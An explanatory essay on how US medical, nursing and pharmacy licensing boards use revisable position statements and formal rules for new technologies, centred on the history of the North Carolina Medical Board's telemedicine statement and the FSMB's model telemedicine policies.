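# How Medical, Nursing and Pharmacy Boards Have Used Revisable Guidance for New Technologies, and What It Means for AI Governance

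## Professional boards, their statements and their rules

In the United States, state governments rather than the federal government license doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Each state legislature passes a practice act for each profession and gives a licensing board the power to enforce it. The board issues licenses, investigates complaints, and disciplines people who break the law or practice unsafely. It also tells the profession what it expects, mainly through rules and statements. A rule is a binding text that the board adopts through the notice, comment and publication steps in the state's administrative procedure act, the statute governing how state agencies make decisions. A statement is any guidance the board issues without those steps, whether the board calls it a position statement, a policy, a guideline or an advisory opinion.

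Boards have often responded to a new technology by issuing a statement, because they can rewrite one at an ordinary meeting. A board may then update its statement promptly, or it may leave an old one on its website for years as practice changes. People who write rules and codes for artificial intelligence face a similar choice, since many intend to revise their texts often. Researchers have studied the general problem as adaptive regulation (regulation planned from the start to be reviewed and changed) and as soft law (norms that set expectations but are not directly enforceable as law).

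### The boards and their national federations

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the medical boards nationally. Its *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* counts more than 50 boards that license MDs, some of which also license osteopathic physicians (DOs), and another 14 that license only DOs. Board members are typically volunteer physicians and members of the public, and in most cases the governor appoints them. License fees fund the boards' work, though the legislature usually sets the budget. Some boards are independent, while others are part of a state health department and may only advise it. The volunteers have to find time to reread old guidance as well as decide cases.

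Public members are common on medical boards but rarely dominate them. *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards* (Wojcieszak, 2021) found that public members make up at least a quarter of the voting members on nearly half of the boards, and that more than half of all public members have no measurable medical background.

The states, the District of Columbia and four territories have 59 nursing boards between them, according to *About Nursing Regulatory Bodies* from the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN). Their members usually include registered nurses, practical nurses, advanced practice nurses and consumers (American Nurse, 2018). Pharmacy Times' *Nonpharmacist Membership on Boards of Pharmacy Continues to Expand* (2025) reported that pharmacy boards have 5 to 17 members, with a median of 8, and that 74% of the 422 seats nationally are reserved for pharmacists.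 In North Carolina, the state's pharmacists elect every board member except the one who represents the public. According to the same article, no data link a particular board size or make-up to better results for patients.

The federations write model policies that a board can adopt, adapt or ignore. They cannot give a board orders. The FSMB lists 49 public policies, which it intends "to give guidance and encourage consistency" among the boards. The *Model Pharmacy Acts/Rules* of the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) offers wording that boards may use when they draft laws or rules. In May 2026, delegates from the pharmacy boards sought wider access to vaccination by resolving that NABP would change its own model and then encourage boards to adopt it (NABP, 2026).

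The federations also revise their models at different speeds. NABP publishes an updated model each July or August, after a cycle that starts with task forces the previous fall, and a separate committee reviews the whole text every five years. The nursing council, which is slower, last revised its Model Act and Model Rules in 2021, set up a committee to rework them in July 2023, and put the result to its members in August 2026, according to its meeting papers (NCSBN, 2026). The draft included a new article on emerging technologies, which the drafters kept broad because the technology was changing so quickly. The delegates adopted the revisions, but a new model has no effect on nurses in a state until that state's legislature or board acts on it.

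### How a board makes a rule

State procedures differ in detail, but North Carolina's is a fair example. The steps below follow the North Carolina General Assembly's *Article 2A. Rules*.

1. The board confirms that a statute expressly authorizes the rule. If the rule would cost the people it affects $1 million or more over five years, the board also prepares an economic analysis, and the state budget office has to approve it.
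2. The board publishes the proposed text, with its reasons, on its website and in the North Carolina Register, the state's official bulletin.
3. The board takes comments for at least 60 days. It holds a public hearing if anyone asks for one in writing within 15 days of publication.
4. The board considers the comments and votes, no later than 12 months after the comment period closes. If it has changed the text substantially, it publishes the new version and takes comments again. Under a 2025 amendment, a rule in the $1 million class needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a rule costing $10 million or more needs all of them.
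5. Within 30 days of the vote the board sends the rule to the Rules Review Commission, a separate state body that checks it against legal standards. If the commission objects and the board will not revise, the rule dies, as the flowchart in the North Carolina Office of Administrative Hearings' *Permanent Rulemaking Process* (2024) makes plain.
6. An approved rule normally takes effect on the first day of the following month. If ten or more people have objected in writing and asked for legislative review, the rule waits for the next session of the legislature, which can pass a bill to block it.

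The legal minimum time for making a rule is fairly short. Under a publication schedule from the North Carolina Office of Administrative Hearings, a board that published its text on December 15, 2017 could close comments on February 13, 2018 and have a rule in force on April 1, three and a half months after publication. That period doesn't include drafting, economic analysis or any objection.

Real projects can take far longer. The Washington Medical Commission's *Allopathic physicians (MD) chapter rule review* (2025) schedules a notice of inquiry for May 2025, followed by workshops and a formal proposal in August 2026, with rules in force in mid-2027. This revision, which covers much of a chapter, would take about two years. A single amendment might go faster.

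North Carolina boards can act more quickly by making temporary or emergency rules. A temporary rule needs about 30 business days' notice and lapses after 12 months at the latest. An emergency rule needs no notice but lapses after 60 days unless the board has submitted a temporary rule to replace it. Either kind requires the board to show a specific need, such as a serious and unforeseen threat to public health or, for a temporary rule, a recent statute or court order, and the arrival of a new technology is not enough by itself.

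### How a board issues a statement

No single statutory procedure governs statements as Article 2A governs rules, so boards largely design their own. The Washington Medical Commission, the state's medical board, adopted one of the more elaborate procedures in August 2025, basing it largely on the consultation process of Ontario's medical regulator. Under the procedure, *Interactive and Transparent Development of Evidence-based Policies*, anyone can ask the commission's policy committee to consider a new statement. If the committee agrees, a work group reviews the research, complaints on the subject, and what other boards and the FSMB have said. It then writes a draft, which the committee reviews in public. The commission posts the draft for 28 days of comment, and the committee revises it in response. The state's Secretary of Health then reviews it, and the full commission votes on the final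 text in a public meeting.

The commission does not say how long the whole process takes. Its rules require at least four regular meetings a year, and the procedure calls for discussion at several meetings, so a statement that goes through every step probably takes some months. That is slower than the overnight changes usually associated with guidance. Still, the Secretary can comment on a statement but not veto it, no outside commission checks the text against legal standards, and the commission can waive any step in an emergency.

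The North Carolina Medical Board describes a lighter routine, in which its policy committee writes new statements and revisits old ones "on a rolling basis". The board's *2024 Position Statement Year-in-Review* (2024) lists one new statement, eight revised ones, and two that the committee reviewed without material change.

### What each can do in a disciplinary case

A board can discipline a licensee for breaking a rule but not for departing from a statement. In North Carolina, Article 2A forbids an agency to enforce a guideline that meets the legal definition of a rule unless the agency has adopted it as one. That definition covers any statement of general applicability that implements or interprets a statute. But the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 150B-2. Definitions* excludes, among other things, nonbinding interpretations of a statute or rule and the criteria that an agency's staff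 use when they investigate, prosecute or settle cases.

The North Carolina Medical Board's description of its position statements fits both exceptions, in nearly the same words. In *What Are the Position Statements of the Board* (1999, last amended January 2021), the board calls them interpretive statements that explain the laws and rules on practice, and says they also set out criteria for its staff to use in investigations and in prosecuting or settling cases. It cautions that issuing or amending a statement does not create a new standard on that date, and that an enforceable standard may exist on a subject that no statement covers. A statement's existence is little indication of the board's enforcement priorities, and a lack of disciplinary cases under it does not mean the board has abandoned the principle. The board decides each case on its own facts, whether or not a statement covers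 the subject.

In practice, a statement matters mostly before a hearing, when investigators can compare a doctor's conduct with it and board lawyers can use it to decide what settlement to offer. At the hearing, the charge has to rest on a statute or a rule, often a general duty to meet the standard of care, which is the level of care a competent professional would give in the same circumstances. The statement gives doctors advance notice of how the board is likely to interpret that duty. The board's cautions also mean that neither the presence nor the absence of cases proves anything, so a doctor cannot tell from the disciplinary record whether the board still supports an old statement.

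A dispute over the death penalty showed how much force a nonbinding text can have. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Capital Punishment* (2007), a position statement issued that January, declared that a doctor who takes part in an execution departs from the ethics of the profession within the meaning of the state's disciplinary statute. *Medical board decision suspends executions in NC* (2007) reported that three executions were halted within three weeks and that the Department of Correction stopped scheduling more. American Medical News (2009) reported that in May 2009 the state's supreme court ruled that the board had exceeded its authority, because state law plainly envisions doctors taking part in some professional capacity. The board lost because its statement conflicted with a statute, but a board can also lose because it has made what amounts to a rule without following the required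 procedure, the objection at issue in later litigation over telemedicine in Texas.

### The three technologies

Telemedicine is medical care that a clinician provides to a patient in another place, by video, telephone, written messages or devices that send readings from the home. For boards, it raises the questions of whether a doctor can properly diagnose and prescribe without an in-person examination and which state's license the doctor needs.

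Genetic testing is the laboratory analysis of a person's DNA, RNA or chromosomes to find variants that cause disease, raise the risk of it, or affect how the body handles a drug. Many results are probabilities rather than diagnoses, and laboratories sometimes reclassify a variant when new evidence emerges. A result can also reveal something about the patient's relatives.

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations. It ranges from an alert that two drugs interact to a machine-learning model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The main question for a board is who is responsible for the outcome when a clinician follows or overrides the software.

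### The argument over easy revision

The argument for statements is that boards can update them as technology changes. A board that learns something new about remote prescribing can revise its guidance without preparing an economic analysis or waiting for the legislature. Rules can go badly out of date. Washington's 2025 draft shows that a rule on medical training still cited a list of specialties from 2017–2018, although the commission had amended the rule in 2024. A drafter asked whether the text could refer to the most current version, and a colleague replied that state law requires a rule to name the specific edition. Another provision still made an allowance for foreign-trained doctors licensed in another state before 1958, who one drafter estimated would now be about 88.

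A drawback of statements is that nothing forces a board to review them, whereas some states require boards to review their rules. North Carolina boards must review every rule at least once every ten years, and with a few exceptions a rule that misses its review expires. Statements fall outside the state's definition of a rule, so they can stay up indefinitely without review. Washington requires its medical commission to review its rules every five years. The commission's policy committee also reviews existing statements, but its procedure sets no interval for these reviews.

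The Washington State Legislature seems to share some of this worry. It treats current statements as advisory only and encourages agencies, including boards, to convert long-standing ones into rules. Anyone can petition for a conversion, and the agency must answer within 60 days, but it does not have to revise the statement.

A review requirement does not guarantee that outdated text will be caught either. The commission refiled the section containing the pre-1958 provision in 2020 but left the provision in, and a drafter questioned it only five years later. North Carolina's law is stronger because a board that misses a review loses the rule. Boards face no comparable penalty for forgetting a statement, so whether statements get reviewed depends on whether the board sets a schedule and keeps to it.

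### Timely update, drift and neglect

Judging whether a board has used its freedom well requires comparing the dates on its documents with the dates of outside events. Three outcomes need separate tests.

An update is timely if the board revises the affected passage within two years of a material change in technology, practice or law. The two-year limit is a judgment, based on the roughly two years that Washington's rule revision will take. A statement that takes longer to update than a rule would has lost the speed that justified using a statement. A recent "amended" date is not enough to show that an update was timely, because the board may have changed a different passage.

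Drift occurs when practice or law changes but the text does not, so the text has a different effect that nobody chose. A requirement to examine patients in person has little effect when video visits are rare, but once they are common it forbids a large part of ordinary practice. Drift does not imply fault, since the board may not have noticed it.

A board counts as having neglected a statement only if it recorded no decision about it and either the review date has passed or there is evidence, such as a complaint in the minutes, that the board knew the statement needed revisiting. A board that reviews a statement and records a decision to keep the wording has not neglected it, even if the decision was poor. The test relies on public records, so a board that discussed a statement but recorded nothing will look worse than it was.

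Revision lag is the time from the material change to the matching change in the text, regardless of the document's age. If the board has not yet made the change, the lag is open and is at least as long as the time elapsed so far. Changes in law are easy to date, but changes in practice usually spread over months or years, so the lag for them is often best given as a range.

In an invented example, a board adopts a statement on March 1, 2015 that covers consultations by telephone and live video. On July 1, 2017 the state's main hospitals begin offering consultations by written message, which the statement does not mention. On September 1, 2018 the board discusses written messages and records a decision to leave the text alone. On January 1, 2020 it amends the statement to cover them. The text is then 58 months old, but the revision lag is 30 months, counted from July 2017, so the update is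 not timely. The statement drifted for the first 14 of those months, until the board recorded its decision. If the board had instead promised a review by September 2018 and let the date pass without recording anything, the lag would still be 30 months, but there would also have been neglect.

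## Scheduled review: the North Carolina Medical Board's telemedicine statement

The North Carolina Medical Board has issued five versions of its position statement on telemedicine since July 2010. Many of the drafts, agendas and minutes are still on its website, so readers can date each revision and sometimes see what prompted it. The statement is a good test of scheduled review because, some months before adopting it, the board had promised to re-examine all its statements at fixed intervals.

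### The four-year promise

The North Carolina Medical Board decided at its meeting of November 18–20, 2009, that its Policy Committee would review position statements at least once every four years. The meeting appears in the *Board Meetings Archive*, and the board's *Minutes* (2010) for May restate the decision. In January 2010 the board adopted a schedule and required the committee to offer every review to the full board for input, and to document and report each review even if nothing changed.

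The second condition lets a reader tell whether the board chose to keep a text or failed to look at it. In May 2010 the committee reviewed the statement that explains what position statements are and recommended no changes, and the board recorded its agreement. Some of the other texts on the list that spring were more than ten years old, such as an October 1999 joint statement with the nursing and pharmacy boards on pain relief for dying patients. The *Policy Committee Meeting* (2011) packet shows that the committee was still working through the list the following January.

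The board promised only reviews, which may not lead to amendments. The date line on the telemedicine statement lists only its adoption and latest amendment, so a gap of more than four years between versions does not prove that the board missed a review.

### The versions of 2010, 2014 and 2019

The first version took 14 months to write. In May 2009 the board asked a staff lawyer, Todd Brosius, to draft a comprehensive policy from material by the American Medical Association, the FSMB, the state medical society and the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield. He had a draft by September, and the board published it in full for comment. Under the draft, doctors were to obtain a patient's informed consent before treating the patient remotely. In January 2010 a board committee approved the text unchanged, but the full board held it back to find out more about consent. In May a radiologist told the committee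 that nearly all radiology was now done remotely and that the specialty did not rely on informed consent. The committee decided that the passage covered so few cases that it distracted more than it helped, and the board cut it.

The statement the board adopted in July 2010 held remote doctors to the same standard of care as other doctors. It did not require an in-person examination if the technology gave the doctor the same information. Later versions kept both principles but changed much else. The passage on controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids and stimulants that the law restricts because people misuse them, changed most.

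| Version | Months since the previous version | Position on prescribing controlled substances by telemedicine |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | – | No section on prescribing |
| November 2014 | 52 | For pain: not consistent with the standard of care. For other conditions: obey the law and take part in the state's prescription reporting system |
| March 2019 | 52 | For pain: not consistent with the standard of care if the patient's only encounter is by telemedicine and no other licensed provider takes part in the evaluations. Other conditions: as before |
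| September 2023 | 54 | For any condition: below the standard of care if the only encounter is by telemedicine |
| March 2024 | 6 | Telemedicine-only encounters may be unsuitable in some circumstances, including the treatment of pain |

The 2014 revision responded to a complaint from doctors and companies. In a column about the changes, the North Carolina Medical Board acknowledged a widespread belief that its earlier statements did not support prescribing after a remote consultation. The new text made clear that doctors could prescribe if they had enough information for a diagnosis. Some people had also asked for a list of treatments suitable for telemedicine, but the columnist rejected the idea because such a list would be out of date "the moment the gavel banged to approve it". The statement has probably lasted partly because its test is based on the standard of care and does not name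 any technology that could become obsolete.

The board did become stricter on one point between draft and adoption. The draft it published for comment, *Board considers revisions to clarify expectations on telemedicine*, only "disfavored" prescribing controlled substances for pain by telemedicine. The adopted *Telemedicine Position Statement* (2014) called the practice inconsistent with the standard of care.

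The North Carolina Medical Board's *Telemedicine* (2019) relaxed that position, as the table shows, and allowed a doctor to rely on another provider's evaluation. It called telemedicine "a useful practice model", where the board had written "a potentially useful tool" in 2014. It also restored informed consent, which the board had cut nine years earlier, this time as paperwork that belongs in the patient's record. Public comment seems to have made little difference in this round, since the January 2019 draft is almost identical to the text the board adopted in March.

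Both of these gaps between versions were 52 months, four months longer than the promised interval. This is roughly consistent with the committee taking up the statement on schedule, after about four years, and drafting and comments then taking a few months. The FSMB's 2014 model policy on telemedicine may also have prompted revision.

### Why the pandemic did not bring the revision forward

Telemedicine use among the board's licensees rose sharply after the 2019 version. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Telemedicine, opioid position statements updated* reports that a 2023 survey found 16% of licensees used telemedicine before the pandemic, 77% used it during the pandemic, and 64% were using it in 2023. The two earlier figures presumably rely on memory, but errors of a few points would not matter given the size of the change. The board wrote that use mushroomed "almost instantly" in 2020.

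The next version came in September 2023, a revision lag of about three and a half years counted from the spring of 2020 and well over the two-year limit for a timely update. In its article, the board said that telemedicine had become a regular part of most licensees' work and that questions had arisen that the old text did not answer, but it did not explain why it had waited.

The 2019 text already allowed doctors to diagnose and prescribe without an in-person visit, apart from the limit on controlled substances for pain, and emergency waivers took care of the most urgent licensing problems. A board with a stricter statement would have had to act in March 2020, but North Carolina's could leave its statement unchanged while it dealt with everything else.

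The schedule is probably the other part of the explanation. The pandemic began about a year after the March 2019 amendment, so the next review was not due until March 2023, and the four-year promise did not provide for an early review when practice changed. The committee took up telemedicine as new business on September 21, 2022, according to the agenda for its *Policy Committee Meeting* (2022). Its packet included a document from the FSMB, which had issued a new model policy that year. The review started 42 months after the last amendment, within the four-year limit, but finished after the limit had passed. The board had not neglected the statement, but it timed the review by its schedule and perhaps by the federation's actions.

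Meanwhile, parts of the statement had become outdated. In the 2019 version, the board said that anyone who regularly treated patients in North Carolina by telemedicine should have a North Carolina license. It did not mention patients with a doctor in another state who were in North Carolina for college or on vacation. Few doctors would have run into that gap when 16% of them used telemedicine, but it affected ordinary follow-up appointments once most of them did.

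The 2023 version filled the gap with an exemption for follow-up care of temporary visitors, and it spelled out an existing exemption for out-of-state doctors who occasionally consult with a North Carolina colleague. The board also added sections on scope of practice, selling products to patients, and arranging in-person care when a remote visit is not enough, along with a short passage on AI tools. Doctors could now establish a relationship with a new patient through messages as well as live video. In several places the board replaced "must" with "should" or "encouraged". For example, licensees "must" provide or rely on an appropriate evaluation under the 2019 version, but "are encouraged to" do so under the 2023 version. The softer verbs suit a text that the board cannot enforce directly, but they make it harder for doctors to know what minimum the board expects.

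### The missing words, 2023–2024

The board took comments on its draft until April 27, 2023, according to its archived notice, *Updated and expanded* (2023). The draft stayed close to the 2019 position on controlled substances. Under the draft, a doctor who prescribed them "for the treatment of pain" fell below the standard of care if the only patient encounter was by telemedicine. Doctors prescribing them for other conditions had to comply with state and federal law and take part in the state's reporting system.

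After the comment period, the agenda for the committee's July 19 meeting (*Policy Committee Meeting* (2023)) listed a marked-up draft with "additional changes". The committee later asked staff to make one more change and sent the statement to the full board, which adopted it at its September 20–22 meeting. The text attached to the North Carolina Medical Board's *Board Meeting Minutes* (2023) no longer contained the words "for the treatment of pain", so the limit on remote prescribing for pain now applied to every controlled substance. A doctor could still prescribe remotely if a suitably trained provider had carried out the initial evaluation.

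The board gave no reason for the deletion in those minutes and did not identify the final change it had asked staff to make, so the deletion may have been that change or may already have been in the July draft. In its public announcement, the board listed "expanded guidance on prescribing" among the new content but did not mention that its position had become stricter. A doctor who read only the announcement could easily have missed the stricter position.

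ATA Action (2023), the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, wrote to the board on December 12, 2023 to object. Its members provide care by telemedicine and so had a commercial interest in the wording. It had supported most of the April draft, but it complained that the board had made a substantive change after comments closed, without posting a new draft or giving anyone a chance to respond. It predicted that rural patients would lose treatment, citing official estimates that 92 counties had shortages of primary care and 93 had shortages of mental health care. It was particularly worried about people receiving medication for opioid addiction through remote visits. It added that the new position was stricter than the law in four nearby states and stricter than federal policy, since the Drug Enforcement Administration had extended its pandemic flexibilities for remote prescribing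 through December 2024. It asked the board to restore the old wording and to consult before changing it again.

The board's own documents support much of the letter. They show a substantive change in wording between the draft and the adopted text. The association wrote that the July agenda had given no sign that the board would discuss telemedicine, but the committee's agenda for that month lists it. The association may have checked only the full board's agenda. Even so, an agenda item would not have shown which words were about to be removed. The evidence of harm to patients is weaker. The association described what could happen but did not report any patient who had lost treatment or any doctor who had faced discipline in the first three months.

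The board responded quickly. In January 2024, staff gave the committee a timeline of the changes and a summary of the concerns, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *Board Meeting Minutes* (2024). The minutes refer to a "change in the Board's position" on conditions other than pain, so the board did not treat the deletion as a typing error, but they contain no explanation for the change. The committee had a proposal to return to the wording used before September 2023, but some members had doubts about that wording too, and the committee asked staff for a new version of the paragraph.

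In March the committee concluded that the new version had answered the stakeholders' concerns, and the board adopted it (*Board Meeting Minutes*, 2024). In the revised paragraph, the board no longer claims that prescribing controlled substances remotely falls below the standard of care, even for pain. It writes instead that telemedicine-only encounters "may not be deemed suitable in specific circumstances", and it gives pain treatment as one example without naming the others. The board ended the dispute partly through this vaguer wording. A doctor who treats anxiety or attention disorders by video can conclude that the September ban is gone, but cannot tell from the text whether the board has reservations about a particular case.

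The episode lasted six months, and the board fixed the wording about 100 days after the association's letter. If the statement had been a rule, the board would have had to take a second round of comments on the September deletion. *Policy Committee offers new position statement on telemedicine* (2009) explains that, for statements, the board's practice is only to publish a proposal before the full board considers it. Nothing required the board to publish again when the text changed. This flexibility let it make the deletion without notice and later correct the wording quickly.

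The board handled the correction the same way. Staff circulated the new paragraph to committee members, and when the board adopted the text, it sent copies to the people who had complained. It did not invite public comment, although the committee's March packet, *Policy Committee Meeting* (2024), included a marked-up version. At the March meeting, the board decided to send a different draft, on innovative treatments, to stakeholders for comment before going further. Whether the public is invited to comment on a change therefore depends on the committee's judgment at the time.

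The episode also casts doubt on the board's claim that its statements only explain existing standards. If the claim were true, the standard of care for prescribing a controlled substance remotely would have had to tighten in September 2023 and loosen again by March 2024, with no reported change in medicine in between. It seems more likely that the board changed its mind or had never fully settled the question.

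Turnover on the committee may have contributed. Of the five members who began the review in September 2022, only William Brawley was on the six-member committee that finished it a year later. By January 2024 four of those six had left the committee, including the chair, whose term on the board had ended in October. So most of the members who dropped the words were not on the committee that had to sort out the result. The staff provided more continuity. Brosius, who had drafted the original statement in 2009, was still staffing the committee when he described the work on the board's podcast, MedBoard Matters.

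### The review due in September 2024

When the board adopted the September 2023 version, it decided to revisit the statement "in or around September 2024" because telemedicine was still developing and its use was growing. This was a much tighter commitment than the four-year rule. The timing was sensible, since the federal flexibilities were due to expire three months after the planned review.

There is no sign that the review took place. It was due on September 18, 2024, but that day's agenda, *Policy Committee Meeting* (2024), lists other subjects, including social media, medical records and the use of ketamine. A member could have raised telemedicine under the open item "Additional Position Statements for Review", but the board published no result. Telemedicine is also absent from the committee's July and November 2024 agendas. The *NCMB Position Statement 2025 Year-In-Review* does not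 list it among the statements reviewed that year, with or without changes. In May 2026 the North Carolina Medical Board's *Telemedicine* (2024) still carried its March 2024 date.

The board revisited the statement early, between January and March 2024, but the committee looked at only one paragraph, in response to complaints. The board had promised to check that the whole statement was still current, and had set a date for doing so. That date passed, and no decision appears on the board's agendas or year-end lists. This meets the test for neglect, though a short discussion under the open agenda item would not show up in those documents.

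The consequences so far are probably small, because most of the text dates from 2023 and rests on the general standard of care, so it goes out of date slowly. The failure matters more as evidence about scheduled review. The minutes recorded a review date, the statement had just caused a public dispute, and a change in federal policy was approaching, yet the review did not visibly happen.

### How the board chooses what to review

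The committee keeps a tracking chart of its position statements. In January 2024 it gave the chart a "cursory overview", according to the minutes, and members named four statements they were interested in reviewing. In March they asked staff to circulate the chart again before the May meeting so that they could pick out any others that were "particularly ripe for review". The minutes of these two meetings do not mention the four-year interval or identify any statement as overdue. The committee seems to let members choose statements from the chart, so one that nobody picks can wait.

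The board has kept reviewing its statements while choosing them this way. All four statements that members named in January were on the committee's May 2024 agenda in some form, although the board did not finish amending the one on audio and video recordings until 2025. In 2025 the board amended 11 statements and reviewed three more without material changes. Including the 10 existing statements it covered in 2024, it completed 24 reviews in two years. It still reports the reviews that changed nothing, as it promised in 2010. The 2025 amendments included the statement explaining what position statements are, last amended in January 2021, so the board returned to at least that one after about four years.

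The telemedicine statement was easy to overlook in this system because the chart showed an amendment in March 2024, though the board had rewritten only one paragraph. If the board counts four years from that amendment, the next review is due in March 2028, when most of the text will have gone four and a half years without review.

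## How national model policies on telemedicine reach state medical boards

The North Carolina board reopened its own telemedicine statement in September 2022, five months after the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted a new model telemedicine policy. A model policy binds nobody until a board or legislature acts on it, so there are two delays to measure, the time the federation takes to revise its text and the time each board then takes to follow.

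### Four texts in 26 years

The earliest text in the series is *A Model Act to Regulate the Practice of Medicine Across State Lines*, a draft law for state legislatures that the federation adopted in April 1996. The federation cited it in 2002 and 2014 for the principle that a doctor needs a license in the state where the patient is.

The *Model Guidelines for the Appropriate Use of the Internet in Medical Practice* followed in April 2002, when the concern was doctors prescribing through websites. The drafting committee expected email to "supplement and enhance, but not replace" personal contact. It accepted that a doctor and patient could form a relationship without meeting, but it did not accept treatment based solely on an online questionnaire or consultation.

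In April 2014 the FSMB replaced the guidelines with its *Model Policy for the Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies*. The current version, *The Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies in the Practice of Medicine*, dates from April 2022. The four versions appeared six, twelve and eight years apart.

During the twelve-year gap, boards that wanted national guidance had a document about websites and email. Jones Day's *State Medical Board Delegates Promote New Model Policy on Telemedicine* (2014) described little consensus among regulators in those years, with boards adopting varying rules and guidance. (A partner at the law firm had advised the federation on the 2014 text.)

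Fourteen of the 16 works in the 2014 reference list were already in the 2002 list, including a New York draft from October 2000. The drafters listed a 1996 North Carolina statement on medical records but not that board's 2010 statement on telemedicine, although a North Carolina board member was in the drafting group. They said they also looked at boards' existing telemedicine standards, so the list may not include everything they read.

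### From workgroup to vote

The federation's chair usually starts the process by appointing a workgroup and telling it what to examine. In May 2021 the chair, Kenneth Simons, who had led the 2014 workgroup, asked a new group to evaluate the pandemic's license waivers and loosened limits on where and how doctors could use telemedicine. He also asked it to review recent legislation and separate measures suited to an emergency from those suited to ordinary times. Shawn Parker of the North Carolina board led the nine members, four of whom came from state boards. The others included the president-elect of the American Medical Association and a representative of the American Telemedicine Association.

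The workgroup then circulated a draft, and by February 16, 2022, nine months after the appointment, outside groups were sending in comments. The Alliance for Connected Care, a coalition of health care and technology companies, used its *Request for Comments on Draft Report on the Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies* (2022) to ask for a licensing exception for clinical trials, and the final text has one. The coalition also asked that telephone visits count whenever the doctor and patient agreed that a call was the best choice, but the workgroup did not add that. Other groups may have asked for the same exception, so the letter alone doesn't prove that the coalition won it.

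The last national step is a vote by the House of Delegates, where representatives of the member boards decide federation policy. Lisa Robin, the federation's chief advocacy officer, said the House adopted the 2022 text unanimously (Robeznieks, *Many state medical boards looking to update telemedicine policy*). All four texts date from April, when the federation holds its annual meeting, so a workgroup that misses one meeting probably waits a year for the next.

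The 2022 revision took 11 months from the appointment of the people who worked on it to its adoption. It came eight years after the 2014 text, so about seven years passed before anyone was appointed to revise the policy. The 2002 guidelines took longer to produce. The House called for them in April 2000 and adopted them two years later.

If the pandemic's arrival in March 2020 counts as the material change, the federation took 25 months to revise its policy, slightly over the two-year limit for a timely update. North Carolina's board took 42 months. The federation had no schedule that would have prompted an earlier review. Since 2002 it has advised doctors to re-evaluate their office policies on electronic messages periodically, but none of its three texts on remote care includes a date for its own review. It has revised some other documents more often, including its guide to medical practice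 acts, first issued in 1956, which it described as frequently revised in a 2021 meeting paper.

### What changed between 2014 and 2022

Under both versions, a remote doctor has to meet the standard of care that applies in person, but the federation changed its position on three practical points.

| Point | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio-only contact | "Generally" not telemedicine | May be telemedicine, but only as a substitute when the patient cannot or will not use live video or similar, or when a call is the standard of care for that service |
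| Starting a relationship without a visit or live conversation | Possible by telemedicine if the doctor meets the standard of care. No mention of exchanges that are not live | Possible through live or delayed exchanges, with no earlier in-person meeting, if the doctor meets the standard of care |
| Out-of-state doctor's need for a local license | Always, except when only advising the patient's own doctor | Yes, with exceptions for consultations, screening of complex referrals, follow-up care and clinical trials |

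The second change was smaller than it looks, because the 2014 definition of telemedicine already covered "store and forward" technology, in which a patient sends images or data for a doctor to review later. A board could have read the old text as allowing a relationship to begin that way, and the 2022 version made this explicit. The federation also refined its objection to questionnaires. It now rejects diagnosis from a fixed set of questions but accepts questionnaires that adapt to the patient's answers, as long as the doctor can ask more.

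The newer version is less clear about text messages. The workgroup removed the word "generally" from the statement that telemedicine is not an email, instant-messaging or fax exchange, but it also accepted delayed exchanges as a way to begin a doctor-patient relationship. A doctor who treats a new patient through a secure messaging app could find support in the document both for and against the practice.

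The third change mattered most to patients who travel. A student at an out-of-state college, or a patient home again after surgery at a distant hospital, could now keep seeing the same doctor by video without the doctor getting another license. The exceptions cover only established problems and ongoing care. If the patient raises a different condition, the doctor "must" refer the patient locally or get a license under the general passage, but "may consider" sending the patient to local care under the passage on temporary visitors. A board that copies both passages will have inconsistent guidance on this point.

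### The dispute over the telephone

The sentence about audio-only calls met opposition before the House voted on it. Teladoc, a company that mostly used the telephone and also went to court against the Texas board, protested at a committee hearing the day before the vote. Its chief medical officer said that patient groups and the health system Kaiser Permanente protested too, and that more than 95% of Teladoc's customers chose the telephone even when they had video (Conn, 2014, *Newly approved telehealth guideline causes a stir*). The American Telemedicine Association also proposed amendments, but the House accepted none of them (Stewart, 2014, *Federation of State Medical Boards Passes Model Telemedicine Policy*).

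The association's spokesman, Linkous, objected in Health Data Management's *ATA Contests New State Telemedicine Guidelines* that these ways of communicating were already well accepted by government agencies and health plans. The association's written comments on the policy as a whole were mostly supportive.

Five days after the vote, eight groups complained to the federation's new chair that a limited set of stakeholders had drafted the policy, and they asked for another workgroup that included patients and employers (Hunt, Honberg and colleagues, *Open Letter to Federation of State Medical Boards*, 2014). The 2014 group's membership supports part of the complaint. All seven members came from state boards, and the four outside experts included an insurer's representative and Roy Schoenberg, chief executive of the video company American Well. None represented patients. Schoenberg welcomed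 the finished policy as "a bold step". There is no evidence that he wrote the sentence on telephones, but it stood to benefit his company and hurt its competitor.

The federation replied that critics had misread the text. Its press release, FSMB's *State Medical Boards Adopt Policy Guidelines for Safe Practice of Telemedicine* (2014), described the guidelines as giving doctors flexibility to use anything from telephone and email to videoconferencing. In KFF Health News' *Telemedicine Policy Draws Opposition From Patient Advocates, Health Care Providers*, chief executive Humayun Chaudhry said the policy "is not designed to limit the use of the telephone" and that the concern was care that went on for months or years by telephone alone. Amy Comstock Rick of the Parkinson's Action Network answered that the federation could not adopt one thing in writing and then explain that it had meant another.

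Rick had the stronger argument, because boards would copy the text and not the press release. The text was also ambiguous. Vermont's board read the definition as leaving ordinary telephone calls outside the policy, neither covered nor forbidden. Critics feared that boards and insurers would conclude that telephone care was improper. Jones Day read the definition as allowing telephone follow-up once a doctor had properly established the relationship. A one-line amendment at the 2014 meeting could have settled the matter, but the wording stayed in place for eight years. When the federation appointed another workgroup in 2021, the American Telemedicine Association had a seat but patient groups still did not.

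### How many boards followed

The federation's table *Telemedicine Policies* (updated July 2020) is the best national record of how boards regulated telemedicine, with one entry for each of the 68 boards.

Forty-nine entries cite a statute, 24 cite a rule and 23 cite a statement. Many cite more than one kind, and two cite none. The statute count is generous because some of the statutes concern insurance coverage, not medical practice. Of the 23 entries with a statement, 19 also cite a statute, so most boards that used revisable guidance worked alongside a law that only the legislature could change. North Carolina's board is one of four with only a statement.

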